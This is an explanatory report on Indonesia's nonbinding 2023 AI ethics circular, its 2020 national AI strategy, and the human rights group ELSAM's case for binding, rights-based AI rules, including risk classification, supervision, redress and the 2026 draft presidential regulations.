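# ELSAM on Indonesia's AI ethics circular and national AI strategy

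## ELSAM, the ethics circular and the national AI strategy

Indonesia has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Its general AI policy rests on a national strategy that the government launched in August 2020 and an ethics circular that the Minister of Communication and Informatics signed in December 2023. Neither creates duties that the state can enforce against a private company. The Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), an Indonesian human rights organisation, has argued that the country also needs binding rules.

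### ELSAM

ELSAM was founded in August 1993 and is based in Jakarta. According to Devex's *Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)*, it aims to develop and protect civil and political rights and other human rights, based on the 1945 Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Asia Society's *The Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)* lists research on human rights in business, technology and cities, as well as work on past human rights abuses and human rights education.

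ELSAM's main spokesperson on AI in the press has been Wahyudi Djafar, its executive director at the time. He took part in a public discussion on AI regulation at Gadjah Mada University (UGM) in Yogyakarta on 8 March 2024. The other speakers included the vice minister of communication, Nezar Patria, and Microsoft's local director of government relations, Ajar Edi, UGM reported. According to the UGM Faculty of Philosophy, ELSAM and the ministry co-organised the event. *The Urgency of AI Regulation for Developing Countries* (Nugraha and Shinta D, 2024) reports that on 26 June 2024 ELSAM held its own discussion and presented recommendations to the ministry for a ministerial regulation on AI. ELSAM also contributed, with sixteen other organisations, to a July 2025 position paper, *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025), whose positions are the coalition's and not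 necessarily ELSAM's.

An earlier collaboration affects how people read ELSAM's proposals. On 30 October 2023, seven weeks before the minister signed the circular, the consultancy Access Partnership released a report on generative AI and the future of work in Indonesia, in collaboration with ELSAM and with support from Microsoft. Microsoft's announcement, *Unlocking New Economic Opportunities with AI Technology Responsibly* (2023), gives the report's main estimate, which is that using generative AI to complement people's work could unlock US$243.5 billion of productive capacity, equal to 18% of Indonesia's GDP in 2022. The announcement gives no date for reaching this potential. It also lists access and skills, risk management, and room for innovation as things the country would have to address.

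The report makes it hard to portray ELSAM as hostile to the technology. Sceptical readers may want to know that ELSAM worked on it with Microsoft, which binding AI rules would probably cover. But one joint report is weak evidence of influence, and Microsoft's representative said at the launch that more oversight and new laws were appropriate.

### The ethics circular

Budi Arie Setiadi, then the minister, signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on 19 December 2023. Susanto (2023) wrote in *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* that it contains three policies, which cover ethical values, their implementation, and responsibility in using and developing AI.

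The circular addresses three groups, according to *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. The first is businesses under code 62015 of Indonesia's industrial classification, which covers consultation, analysis and programming that use AI technology. The other two are public and private electronic system operators, a legal term for bodies that run an electronic system for users, which covers far more than AI developers. Budi said that foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, such as Meta and Google, should heed the guidance too, according to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan sebagai Pedoman Para Pelaku*.

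The circular defines AI as a form of programming on a computer device that processes or analyses data accurately. *Indonesia*, a guide by Gunadi, Timur and Miyata (2026) of the law firm ABNR, adds that the ministry counts machine learning, natural language processing, expert systems, deep learning, robotics and neural networks as subsets. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* notes that an older definition, in a 2018 presidential regulation on electronic government, describes AI as machine technology with cognitive functions that learns and solves problems as people do. The ministry's ethics guidelines of mid-2025 instead refer to systems with explicit or implicit objectives that work autonomously or semi-autonomously and produce predictions, recommendations, synthetic content or decisions.

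The circular's main request is that its addressees write and apply internal guidelines on AI ethics, informed by nine values. The table is based on the summary by Assegaf Hamzah & Partners.

| Value | What the ministry expects |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Developers consider equality, justice and order for the common good |
| Humanity | Developers protect human rights, social relations, beliefs and individual opinion |
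| Security | Users and their data are safe, and users' rights take priority |
| Accessibility | All users have an equal right to use the technology |
| Transparency | Operators are open about the data they use, to prevent misuse |
| Credibility and accountability | Information from AI is trustworthy when it reaches the public |
| Personal data protection | Providers comply with existing data protection law |
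| Sustainable development and environment | Providers consider the effects on people, the environment and other living things |
| Intellectual property | Operators respect existing intellectual property law |

Two of the nine values, on personal data and intellectual property, refer to existing binding law. Human oversight is not listed as a separate value, as Gunadi and colleagues note, but the provisions on responsibility introduce it.

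Under those provisions, as Gunadi and colleagues translate them, operators should make sure that AI does not act as a policymaker or decision-maker on matters concerning humanity. Deradjat, Timur and colleagues (2025) translate the clause in much the same way in *TMT 2025*. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners give a weaker version, in which AI must not be the sole determinant of policies and decisions that involve human livelihood. A hospital that lets a model rank its patients and has a doctor approve the ranking would satisfy the weaker wording but might not satisfy the stronger one.

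The remaining provisions are less contentious. Operators should protect society when they use data, prevent racism and other harmful conduct, and use AI to support innovation and problem-solving. They should also comply with the rules that protect users of digital media. Developers should give users, the ministry and the public information about the technology to prevent harm and losses. They should also plan for risks and crises.

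### Why a circular does not bind private firms

Law No. 12 of 2011, on the making of legislation, fixes the order of Indonesia's legal instruments. Below the constitution, the ranks that matter for AI are these:

- A statute, which parliament passes with the president's agreement. Examples are the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 (the PDP Law) and the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 (the ITE Law).
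- A government regulation, which the president issues to carry out a statute, such as Government Regulation No. 71 of 2019 on electronic systems and transactions.
- A presidential regulation, such as the one of 2018 on electronic government.
- A ministerial regulation, which a minister issues and which ranks below the other three but still binds.

A circular is not part of this order. Ary Fitria Nandini, who drafts legislation in the ministry's legal bureau, explained its status in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a written reply to a university student's questions. Nandini wrote that, under a 2021 rule of the national archives agency, a circular is an official document for passing on instructions or guidance from an institution's leadership. It carries no sanctions. The ministry chose the form because it was quick and flexible and could fill a gap while officials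 prepared a ministerial regulation or something higher. Nandini added that binding legislation is still needed.

A regulator therefore cannot penalise a company for disregarding one of the nine values unless its conduct also breaks another law. When Budi presented the circular to the press, he called it ethical guidance without binding force and said that violations would fall under existing law, including the ITE Law and the PDP Law, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. A firm that unlawfully collects personal data to train a model is thus liable under the PDP Law with or without the circular, while a firm that ignores the environmental effects of its system faces no penalty if it breaks no other law. At the same event, Budi promised a legally binding regulation in the near future, the state news agency ANTARA reported. The law firm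 Morrison Foerster, which tracks AI rules by country, still lists the circular as nonbinding interim guidance in 2026.

For one group of addressees the position is more complicated. A ministerial regulation of 2021 already required businesses under code 62015 to prepare and implement an internal policy on data and AI ethics, and the circular offers guidance on what to put in it. Ministerial Regulation No. 15 of 2025, in force since 22 October 2025, has the same requirement. It also obliges these firms to meet competency standards for their expert staff, publicise their technological innovations and report to the ministry each year on data security and governance. Having an ethics policy is thus a legal duty for an AI programming company, while the nine values remain advice about its content. (The industrial classification of 2025 renumbered the activity as 62194, and the ministry has not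 yet amended the regulation to match.)

The ministry may also be able to enforce the ethics requirements indirectly. Article 40A, which parliament added to the ITE Law in its second amendment, makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. To do this, the government may order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take other specific action, and the operator must comply. A senior official has indicated publicly, and may have told Assegaf Hamzah & Partners directly, that the ministry could use this power where firms ignored the ethics requirements. The duty to obey would then come from the statute and the order.

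### The national strategy

The national strategy is older and much broader than the ethics circular. BPPT, the state Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, set up the working group that wrote its *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020). The group's members came from government, universities, industry and what the strategy calls the community. The subgroup on ethics and policy had nineteen members, who represented ministries and agencies, universities, AI professional associations and the technology companies Kata.ai, Nodeflux and Bukalapak, but no human rights organisations.

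Most of the national AI strategy is a development plan. It projects that AI will raise Indonesia's GDP by 10.5% by 2030 and 22.5% by 2045. Its four focus areas are ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and industrial research and innovation. Of the 83 programmes in its 2020–2024 roadmap, nine concern ethics and policy and 38 concern research and innovation.

The strategy also names five priority fields for applying AI, each with projects for early delivery:

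- Health, with a chatbot for information and medical consultation during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- Bureaucratic reform, with government chatbots and a face recognition system to record civil servants' attendance.
- Education and research, with online assessment that adapts to each pupil and sorts pupils by their results.
- Food security, with rice harvest forecasts from satellite images.
- Mobility and smart cities, with software that finds people without masks in footage from public cameras.

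On ethics, the stated mission is AI that accords with Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state philosophy. The authors interpret this as an outlook modelled on the family rather than an individualistic one, putting the people as a whole first while respecting each individual's dignity. They make the protection of human rights a condition of safety, defining a safe system as one that people can test and use without threatening anyone's safety or human rights. They list six requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and privacy, transparency, social and environmental welfare, and diversity with non-discrimination and fairness.

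BPPT describes three ways of arranging human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and then monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. A credit scoring tool could fit any of the three, depending on whether staff review each application, monitor the overall pattern of results, or decide that some loans should not go through the tool. BPPT presents these as possible approaches and does not tie any of them to a particular kind of use.

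They also expected rules with more legal force. Their policy chapter sorts future rules into four kinds: rules for specific technologies such as automated decision-making and face recognition, rules for sectors such as finance and health, liability for unintended harm, and codes of ethics. It calls for an ethics commission under Law No. 11 of 2019 on science and technology. The commission would be an ad hoc, multidisciplinary body able to rule on ethical clearance, supervise compliance with codes of research ethics, and investigate and sanction breaches. BPPT was to audit AI technology until the commission existed.

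The strategy is not legally binding on its own. It proposed that the president enact it as a presidential regulation, which would legally bind each party to its targets. This was a medium-term task because drafting could take more than a year, and the roadmap for 2020–2024 assigned it to the research ministry and the ministry of law and human rights. In mid-2023, a presidential regulation on AI still seemed possible by the end of that year, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Indonesia’s National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

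Gunadi and colleagues report that by August 2026 there had been no significant progress on giving the strategy legal force, although parliament had passed the data protection law that the strategy called for. The government had drafted two other presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a roadmap for 2026–2029 that would update the strategy, but had enacted neither.

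## Why ELSAM wants binding, rights-based rules

ELSAM asked for enforceable protections as early as 2020, when the national strategy appeared, but its call for legally binding AI rules dates from 2024. Most of the evidence for its position comes from press reports of remarks at public events. News sites machine-translated some of these reports, so the general meaning of the remarks is more reliable than their exact wording.

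### ELSAM's comment on the national strategy

In August 2020, days after the government launched the strategy, the ELSAM researcher Alia Yofira Karunian said that it should centre on human needs and be based on fairness, accountability and transparency (Iswara, *Care needed in new national AI strategy*, 2020). Without these principles, she argued, AI would damage human rights. She gave the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found racial bias in its predictions, and the company behind it would not disclose how the algorithm worked. Alia wanted the government to protect personal data, guarantee a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and let people intervene where a system is biased.

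The strategy's six requirements for trustworthy AI already included transparency and fairness, but not accountability. Two years later, Parliament passed the PDP Law, which lets people object to certain automated decisions. This is a weaker version of the right that Alia wanted.

ELSAM does not appear to have published a separate critique of the strategy. According to its subtitle, ELSAM's 2023 book on AI governance, *Tata Kelola Kecerdasan Artificial* by Adzkar Ahsinin and Parasurama Pamungkas, maps the initiatives of various countries and international organisations. The digital rights group SAFEnet analysed the strategy in *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia's Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, but this is not evidence of ELSAM's view.

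### From the first warnings to "legally binding" rules

In mid-November 2023, while the ministry was still collecting comments on its draft ethics guidelines, Djafar said that stronger regulation should accompany advances in AI, according to *Ministry Communication and Informatics prepares AI ethics guidelines guaranteeing security and rights* (Isaac, 2023). He warned that large language models can introduce biases into the content they generate, and that people could use them to produce disinformation that threatens democracy. He also thought AI could strengthen democracy, because the public could ask ChatGPT whether the government was telling the truth. "State officials can no longer lie with AI," he said. That claim was optimistic, since a biased chatbot can also be wrong about the government.

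On 19 January 2024, a month after the minister signed the circular, Djafar welcomed it at a national AI forum in Jakarta. According to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP*, he called it an important lesson for Indonesia in how to respond to AI in well-chosen stages. He said the current stage was based on ethics and that much discussion of policy and standards would follow. OpenGov Asia also reports that he said the aim was to protect citizens' human rights without inhibiting innovation.

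At a workshop on 6 May 2024, Djafar said that a ministerial or presidential regulation should cover general principles, the industrial ecosystem, categories of risk, and institutions, according to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024). He argued for higher-ranking rules on economic grounds. He said Indonesia should become part of the digital technology industry as well as a market for it, and the rules could, for example, require companies to train skilled AI workers. Kompas doesn't report him saying anything about human rights at the workshop.

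He used the phrase "legally binding" on 26 June 2024, when ELSAM presented its recommendations to the ministry at a discussion. VOI's *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo* reports that he described the circular as a reference for developing and using AI, and ELSAM's proposal as a continuation of the same process. ELSAM thus treated the circular as a useful start, but insufficient unless a binding rule followed.

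### The argument and its premises

Djafar did not set out a complete argument in any of these remarks. A reader can assemble one from four premises, two of which are reconstructions:

- AI can harm people's rights. Alia and Djafar both warned of this.
- Companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. This is a reconstruction, based on Djafar's request for something "legally binding".
- Existing statutes leave gaps. This is also a reconstruction. In May 2024 Djafar said only that new AI rules would have links to the ITE Law and the PDP Law.
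- Other states and the UN General Assembly are moving towards regulation. Djafar said this in June 2024.

**Harm to rights.** COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, supports this premise, but the case is more complicated than Alia's brief reference suggests. ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians later showed that an imperfect risk score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. A binding rule against biased AI would therefore have to specify which kind of error matters, or leave the choice to a regulator or the courts.

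COMPAS is also an American case. In Indonesia, judicial AI includes the Smart Majelis system, which recommends which judges should sit on a panel, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Indonesia's criminal justice system* (2026). Prosecutors are only beginning to explore using AI to manage cases and analyse data. The reported case law has concerned deepfakes and digital evidence. In the courts, Indonesian experience so far supports Djafar's worry about false content more than Alia's about automated judgements.

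The ministry accepts that the circular carries no penalty, but Nezar Patria, the vice minister, thought it could still have an effect. At the January forum he called it "soft regulation" that could guide companies and provide a base for higher-ranking rules, InfoKomputer reported. He also said it could influence judges in AI cases under the ITE Law, the PDP Law or the Copyright Law. A heavy penalty would be less likely, he said, if the defendant had respected the circular's values, and more likely if the defendant had disregarded them.

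This would give the circular some weight, but only once a case had reached court under another law, and no judge would have to follow the circular. Nezar was speaking a month after the ministry issued it and describing what he expected to happen.

ELSAM's argument has a weakness here too, because its reported remarks include no evidence that companies have ignored the circular. Guidance can change conduct without sanctions. According to Djawanews, Nezar suggested that a company could meet the transparency value by declaring that its product uses generative AI. A company might do so to reassure its customers. Penalties matter mainly for reluctant firms, and the number of such firms is a separate question.

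**Gaps in existing law**

Nezar answered that the circular complements the ITE and PDP Laws. In October 2024, the ministry also listed the 2019 government regulation on electronic systems among the rules that can minimise AI's risks, according to DataGuidance's *Kominfo announces new AI regulations will prioritize innovation* (2024). Nandini writes that the ministry has no plan yet to amend the ITE Law for AI.

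General laws cover much of what people do with AI, including fraud committed with a cloned voice. They are harder to enforce against some other harms. For example, an employer could lawfully collect applicants' data and then use a model that ranks women lower. Indonesian labour law forbids that discrimination, but a rejected applicant would first have to discover it, and no general AI rule requires the employer to test the model or publish the results.

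**Regulation elsewhere.** Djafar named the European Union, South Korea and Brazil, and their progress since then mostly supports him:

- The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.
- South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines.
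- Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

Later events weakened two of the examples he gave in May 2024. He cited the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. He also expected Japan to follow the EU's legislative approach. Japan did pass an AI law in 2025, but it mainly promotes the technology and sets no fines for companies. A country can therefore pass an AI law without creating the kind of duties ELSAM wants.

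The UN General Assembly's resolution of 21 March 2024 is weaker support for binding rules. In VOI's translation, Djafar said that the Assembly had appealed to member states to prepare AI regulations immediately. The resolution, which is non-binding, only encourages states to develop regulatory and governance approaches. That leaves room for ethics guidance, so Indonesia could have presented the circular as its response. The resolution does support ELSAM's emphasis on rights, because it calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

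Other countries' practice is also weak evidence of what would work in Indonesia. Before issuing the circular, the government said it wanted a "local" approach and did not intend to copy other nations' rules (Juwita, 2023, *Indonesia pursues local, softer approach to AI regulation*). Experts questioned this because Indonesia mostly uses AI developed abroad. Their doubt can support either side, because a country that imports its AI has less influence over how developers build it but more reason to regulate how local lenders, employers and agencies use it.

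### What "rights-based" adds, and the example of a refused loan

A law can be binding without protecting rights. The ITE Law is binding, but prosecutors used it to charge two human rights activists, Haris Azhar and Fatia Maulidiyanti, with defaming a minister. A Jakarta court acquitted them in January 2024.

Rights-based regulation starts from the rights of the people a system affects. It gives them claims they can enforce, and remedies when someone violates those rights. *Implikasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Hak Asasi Manusia* (Amalia, Pitaloka and Mujtahidin, 2025) includes human oversight and remedy among the principles of this approach. Ethics guidance sets out how developers and operators should behave, but gives the people affected no claim against them.

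Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous ones. These duties can be binding, but a company may owe them to a regulator rather than to the person harmed. When the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, Amnesty International said that it failed to incorporate basic human rights principles and put the interests of industry and law enforcement first. ELSAM has drawn on both risk-based and rights-based approaches. Djafar asked for risk categories, and Alia wanted a right that individuals would hold.

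Suppose a shopkeeper in Surabaya applies for a loan through an app. A model scores her application using her payment history, address and phone data, and the app rejects it within a minute. No employee looks at the application.

| What she may want | The circular | The PDP Law |
|---|---|---|
| To know how the lender used her data | Operators should be transparent about data | A right to information about the purpose of the processing, and to a copy of her data |
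| To correct a mistake in the data | No specific provision | A right to correction |
| To challenge the automated refusal | AI should not be a decision-maker on matters concerning humanity | A right to object, if the decision was solely automated and affects her significantly |
| Compensation | None | A right to sue if the lender violated the law in processing her data |
| A penalty for the lender | None | Administrative sanctions, including fines, for breaches of certain duties |

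She could use the circular to argue her case, but it doesn't require any body to hear her. Her argument might also fail, because the lender could deny that a business loan is a matter "concerning humanity". Deradjat and colleagues note that the financial regulator, OJK, has also introduced a code of ethics for AI. In 2025, OJK issued guidance on AI governance for banks. Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan think Indonesia needs comprehensive rules on algorithmic accountability, and they find that the circular and the banking guidance fall short of this.

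The PDP Law gives her much more. Article 10 lets her object to the refusal, but it does not explicitly require the lender to explain the score or have a person reconsider it, and it leaves the procedure to a government regulation. The Jakarta Post's *Navigating the future of data privacy in Indonesia* (2024) reports that the government planned to issue the law's implementing rules in late 2023 but missed that date. It also casts doubt on future enforcement. Without a procedure, she has to rely on the lender's goodwill or sue.

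Now suppose the lender has an employee look at each score and click a button to confirm it, several hundred times a day. This changes nothing for the shopkeeper, but the lender can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that Article 10 does not apply. The lender may also comply with the circular, at least on the milder translation, under which AI must not be the sole determinant of a decision.

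A rights-based rule could give the applicant reasons for the refusal and a review by someone with the time and authority to reverse it, whether or not an employee had confirmed the score. A risk-based rule would apply earlier, requiring the lender or the developer to check the model for bias before use, so she could benefit without complaining. The EU's AI Act partly combines the two by classing the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and including a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither approach would guarantee her the loan, because a human reviewer might also conclude that she could not repay it.

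The example supports the premise that existing law leaves gaps, and it suggests a smaller remedy than a new AI regulation. The government could use the PDP Law's implementing rules to require human review and to specify that a routine click does not count as human involvement. That would help people who face automated decisions based on their personal data but would do little about disinformation, Djafar's other early concern.

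### The case for a softer approach

The ministry's main argument for soft law is speed. Nandini calls circulars, guidelines and codes of ethics a "regulatory shock absorber" that lets an institution respond to technology that moves faster than legislation. The government is updating its 2020 national strategy, for example, partly because generative AI has changed the field since then, and a detailed statute from that year might have become just as outdated.

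There is also an economic argument for the government's approach. Nezar said in October 2024 that the coming AI rules would prioritise innovation. In June 2026 the ministry described its planned regulation as a way to encourage productive use of the technology, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). Widianto reported in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (2026) that the roadmap regulation is meant to promote economic growth, especially through the president's priority programmes. Supporters can cite ELSAM's own joint report with Access Partnership on the economic potential of generative AI. They can also point out that a small Indonesian company would find it harder than Google or Microsoft to afford to comply with new legal duties.

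ELSAM shares part of this outlook. Djafar repeatedly said that rules should leave room for innovation. EngageMedia's *Civil Society Position Paper* (2025), a coalition paper to which ELSAM contributed, called for binding rules together with voluntary self-assessment and channels for redress. The disagreement is about whether people should have enforceable protection while the industry grows or only afterwards.

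The argument from speed has weakened on that question over time, because the ministry intended the circular as a stopgap. In May 2024 Nezar expected a ministerial or presidential regulation before the new government took office that October, followed by discussion of a statute. In October 2026 the government was still preparing its ethics rules and roadmap, according to *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026). People affected by AI have therefore relied on the circular and older laws for almost three years.

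In June 2024 ELSAM was seeking a ministerial regulation, which can bind companies but cannot create criminal penalties, because Law No. 12 of 2011 reserves those for statutes and regional regulations. Some critics now want more. The Jakarta Post's September 2026 editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), called it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely solely on executive orders and administrative decrees. Two months later, Commission I, the parliamentary committee responsible for communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, with the stated aim of catching up with neighbouring countries (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). In May 2024 Nezar had said that Indonesia was at the forefront in Southeast Asia because it would issue regulations while others issued guidelines.

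## ELSAM's proposals on risk classification and oversight

In 2024 ELSAM said which subjects binding AI rules should cover. Press accounts of its proposals give few details of what the rules would require, so it is unclear what effect they would have.

### What ELSAM proposed in 2024

Djafar's list in May 2024 covered general principles, the industrial ecosystem, risk categories and institutions. The recommendations ELSAM presented to the ministry that June ranged from definitions to sanctions, according to Nugraha and Shinta D. They describe only two in any detail, a definition of AI aligned with other countries' laws and a regulatory sandbox. VOI reports that the ministry and Microsoft were among the hosts of the June event.

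No public copy of the June recommendations has turned up, and the press accounts leave several questions open:

- How many risk classes there should be, and what would put a system in each.
- Which uses of AI the government should prohibit.
- Which body should supervise the rules, and whether it should be independent of the ministry.
- What the sanctions should be.
- Whether a person harmed by an AI system could claim a remedy.

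Djafar praised the EU's AI Act in June as very comprehensive on who is responsible for AI and how authorities enforce the rules. That makes the act a likely model, but it doesn't show he wanted Indonesia to copy its risk classes or fines.

The definition of AI determines which systems the rules cover. The circular defines AI as a form of programming, which could include almost any software. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. If a lender's software rejects everyone under 25 because a manager wrote that rule, it probably falls outside the act, although a rejected applicant is no better off than if a model had rejected her. Aligning the definitions would save companies from complying with two, but Indonesia's rules would then have gaps like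 this too.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company applies to test a system under supervision. The company and the regulator agree on limits to the number of users, the duration and the data, and the regulator may relax some rules. The regulator then monitors the results and decides whether the company may launch the system, must change it or should stop. Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, has run a sandbox for financial technology since 2018. According to Nugraha and Shinta D, ELSAM wanted to help people use AI without stifling innovation. The people in the trial still bear the risk, so the AI Act keeps companies liable for damage to others during a test. It is not known whether ELSAM proposed the same.

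### How risk classification works

Risk classification lets a regulator concentrate on the systems that could do the most harm. It usually works in this order:

1. The law defines AI, which settles what it covers.
2. The developer or operator describes what the system is for and whom it affects. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or search a crowd for suspects.
3. Someone estimates how severe the possible harm is and how likely it is. Lawmakers often do part of this in advance by listing sensitive uses, such as hiring.
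4. The estimate or the list puts the system in a class.
5. The class determines the duties, which can range from none to a complete ban.
6. The operator reviews the class if the system or its use changes, or if something goes wrong.

The AI Act has four risk levels. It bans a few uses, sets duties such as testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, requires disclosure of AI use for some others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Who classifies the systems matters more than the number of levels. Companies have a reason to choose a low class for their own systems, but a regulator would need a large staff to classify every system.

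The main objection is that a risk class reflects expected harm, meaning the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, and not the harm a particular person suffers. Suppose a government chatbot that explains how to apply for a licence answers a million questions a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, and that most errors result in a wasted trip. Its expected harm is small, and a regulator could reasonably call it low-risk. But if the chatbot gives a street vendor the wrong deadline and she loses her licence, she will have no right to an explanation or a review where those rights depend on a higher risk class.

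Lawmakers can avoid this by using the risk class to set what an operator must do before anyone is hurt, and giving a right to a remedy to anyone who is hurt, whatever the system's class. The AI Act does this only in part. Anyone may complain to a supervisory authority about a breach, but the right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Extending remedies to every class would cost more, because operators would have to answer complaints about systems that rarely do serious harm. The objection therefore isn't a reason to reject Djafar's request for risk categories, but it does mean that categories alone would not make the rules rights-based.

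### Who would supervise the rules

Djafar's item "institutions" does not specify who would enforce the rules. *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, a February 2024 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, urged the government to decide which institution would be the "hub" for AI regulation. About a week later, according to DataGuidance, Nezar described the government's approach as a combination of horizontal and vertical governance. Horizontal rules apply across the economy, and vertical rules apply to a single sector.

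Existing regulators know their sectors and can start sooner than a new body could. OJK already inspects banks, for example, and could add their credit models to its checks. But relying on them leaves gaps where no regulator has the expertise or the mandate, which may be true of software that ranks job applicants. A new body could cover those gaps and hire specialists, but it could take years to set up. The PDP Law of 2022 required the president to establish a data protection agency, and the government had not done so when the law's two-year transition period ended in October 2024.

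The ministry both regulates AI and promotes investment in it, and other parts of the state use AI. A supervisor inside the ministry might therefore hesitate to penalise an investor or another government body. ELSAM campaigned for an independent data protection authority while parliament was debating the PDP Law, so it would probably want an independent AI supervisor too. This is an inference and does not appear in the 2024 accounts.

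To find out whether a hiring model ranks women lower, a supervisor would need the power to see the model's test results and past decisions, and perhaps to run its own tests. It would also need the power to order changes, suspend the system or impose a fine. A fine would not compensate a rejected applicant, so the rules would also need a complaints process that can reverse decisions or award money, or an easier route to court.

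### The coalition's paper of 2025

The civil society position paper that EngageMedia published in July 2025 covers redress in much more detail. Parasurama Pamungkas, who co-wrote ELSAM's 2023 book on AI governance, was one of the paper's three authors, but the proposals are the coalition's.

The coalition wants a "smart mix" of binding rules and voluntary measures, an idea from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. The main binding measure would be human rights due diligence. A company would have to look for ways its AI could harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, track the results and report on them. The duty would take account of a company's size and revenue and start only after a preparation period. Until then, companies could use a voluntary self-assessment toolkit, which would also suit systems outside the high-risk class.

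The case for self-assessment is the weakest part of the paper. The coalition expects relatively high compliance because self-regulation usually rests on contracts, and it cites customer ratings on online platforms as an example that works. But elsewhere it criticises opaque ratings for cutting the incomes of gig workers, who cannot contest them, so a rating system can evidently satisfy a platform and its customers while harming the people it rates.

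On redress, the coalition found that the government's planned AI roadmap had no effective mechanism. It proposed three remedies:

- Companies that develop or use AI would run their own complaints channels.
- A forum of government, companies, civil society and affected groups would refer victims to legal, psychological or financial help and keep a record of incidents.
- A presumption of liability would require a company to prove that it was not at fault, so the victim would not have to explain how an opaque system failed.

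The last of these would build on the Consumer Protection Law of 1999, which already makes a business prove that it was not at fault when a consumer sues for compensation. The coalition complains that this law assumes a simple sale from a producer to a consumer. An AI product may involve a data supplier, a model developer and a local operator, and the law does little to help the victim work out which of them to sue.

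### The draft presidential regulations

Juwita (2026) reported in June, in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, that the ministry had sent its two draft presidential regulations, on AI ethics and on the 2026–2029 roadmap, to the State Secretariat, which handles documents for the president's signature. The government was still working on both at the end of October, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). The president does not appear to have signed either by early December.

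*Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (Putri, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft dated 27 January 2026, gives the most detailed account of the ethics regulation. The ministry may have changed the text since then. The table compares that draft with what is known of ELSAM's proposals.

| | ELSAM, 2024 | Draft ethics regulation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, as a ministerial or presidential regulation | Binding once the president signs it |
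| Risk classes | Categories, number not known | Unacceptable, high and low |
| Human oversight | Not known | Expected for high-risk systems |
| Supervising body | "Institutions", not specified | Ministries and other institutions, each for its own sector |
| Sanctions | Included, type not known | No full sanctions regime |
| Redress | Not known | Complaints to a ministry or institution, which may forward them to the company |

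The draft's broad high-risk class includes any AI that uses certain sensitive data, such as health, biometric, financial or children's data, as well as AI that could significantly affect areas such as employment, education or law enforcement. A school's spelling app could count as high-risk because it stores children's data, even if it is unlikely to cause harm. The low-risk class includes chatbots that give general public information, like the one that misled the street vendor.

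A company's obligations once it knows its class are less clear. Putri writes that high-risk systems should have stronger governance, which may include bias tests, human oversight and audit trails. This is a lawyer's advice on how to prepare, and the draft may not require all of these steps. Officials have gone further in public. The regulatory news service MLex reports that the framework will require human oversight and impose risk-based obligations on higher-risk AI. MLex's *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* adds that the ethics regulation would require companies to label AI-generated content.

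Supervision would rely heavily on companies' self-assessments. Ministries would report regularly on their sectors, and the communications ministry would run a shared monitoring system, though the draft does not specify the details. The communications ministry could also set up a National AI Ethics Forum to coordinate the work. Ministries, institutions and sector actors would have two years to prepare. None of these measures creates an independent supervisor, and Putri mentions no penalty even for uses classed as unacceptable. A presidential regulation with these terms would outrank the circular and bind companies, but a company that ignored it might face few consequences.

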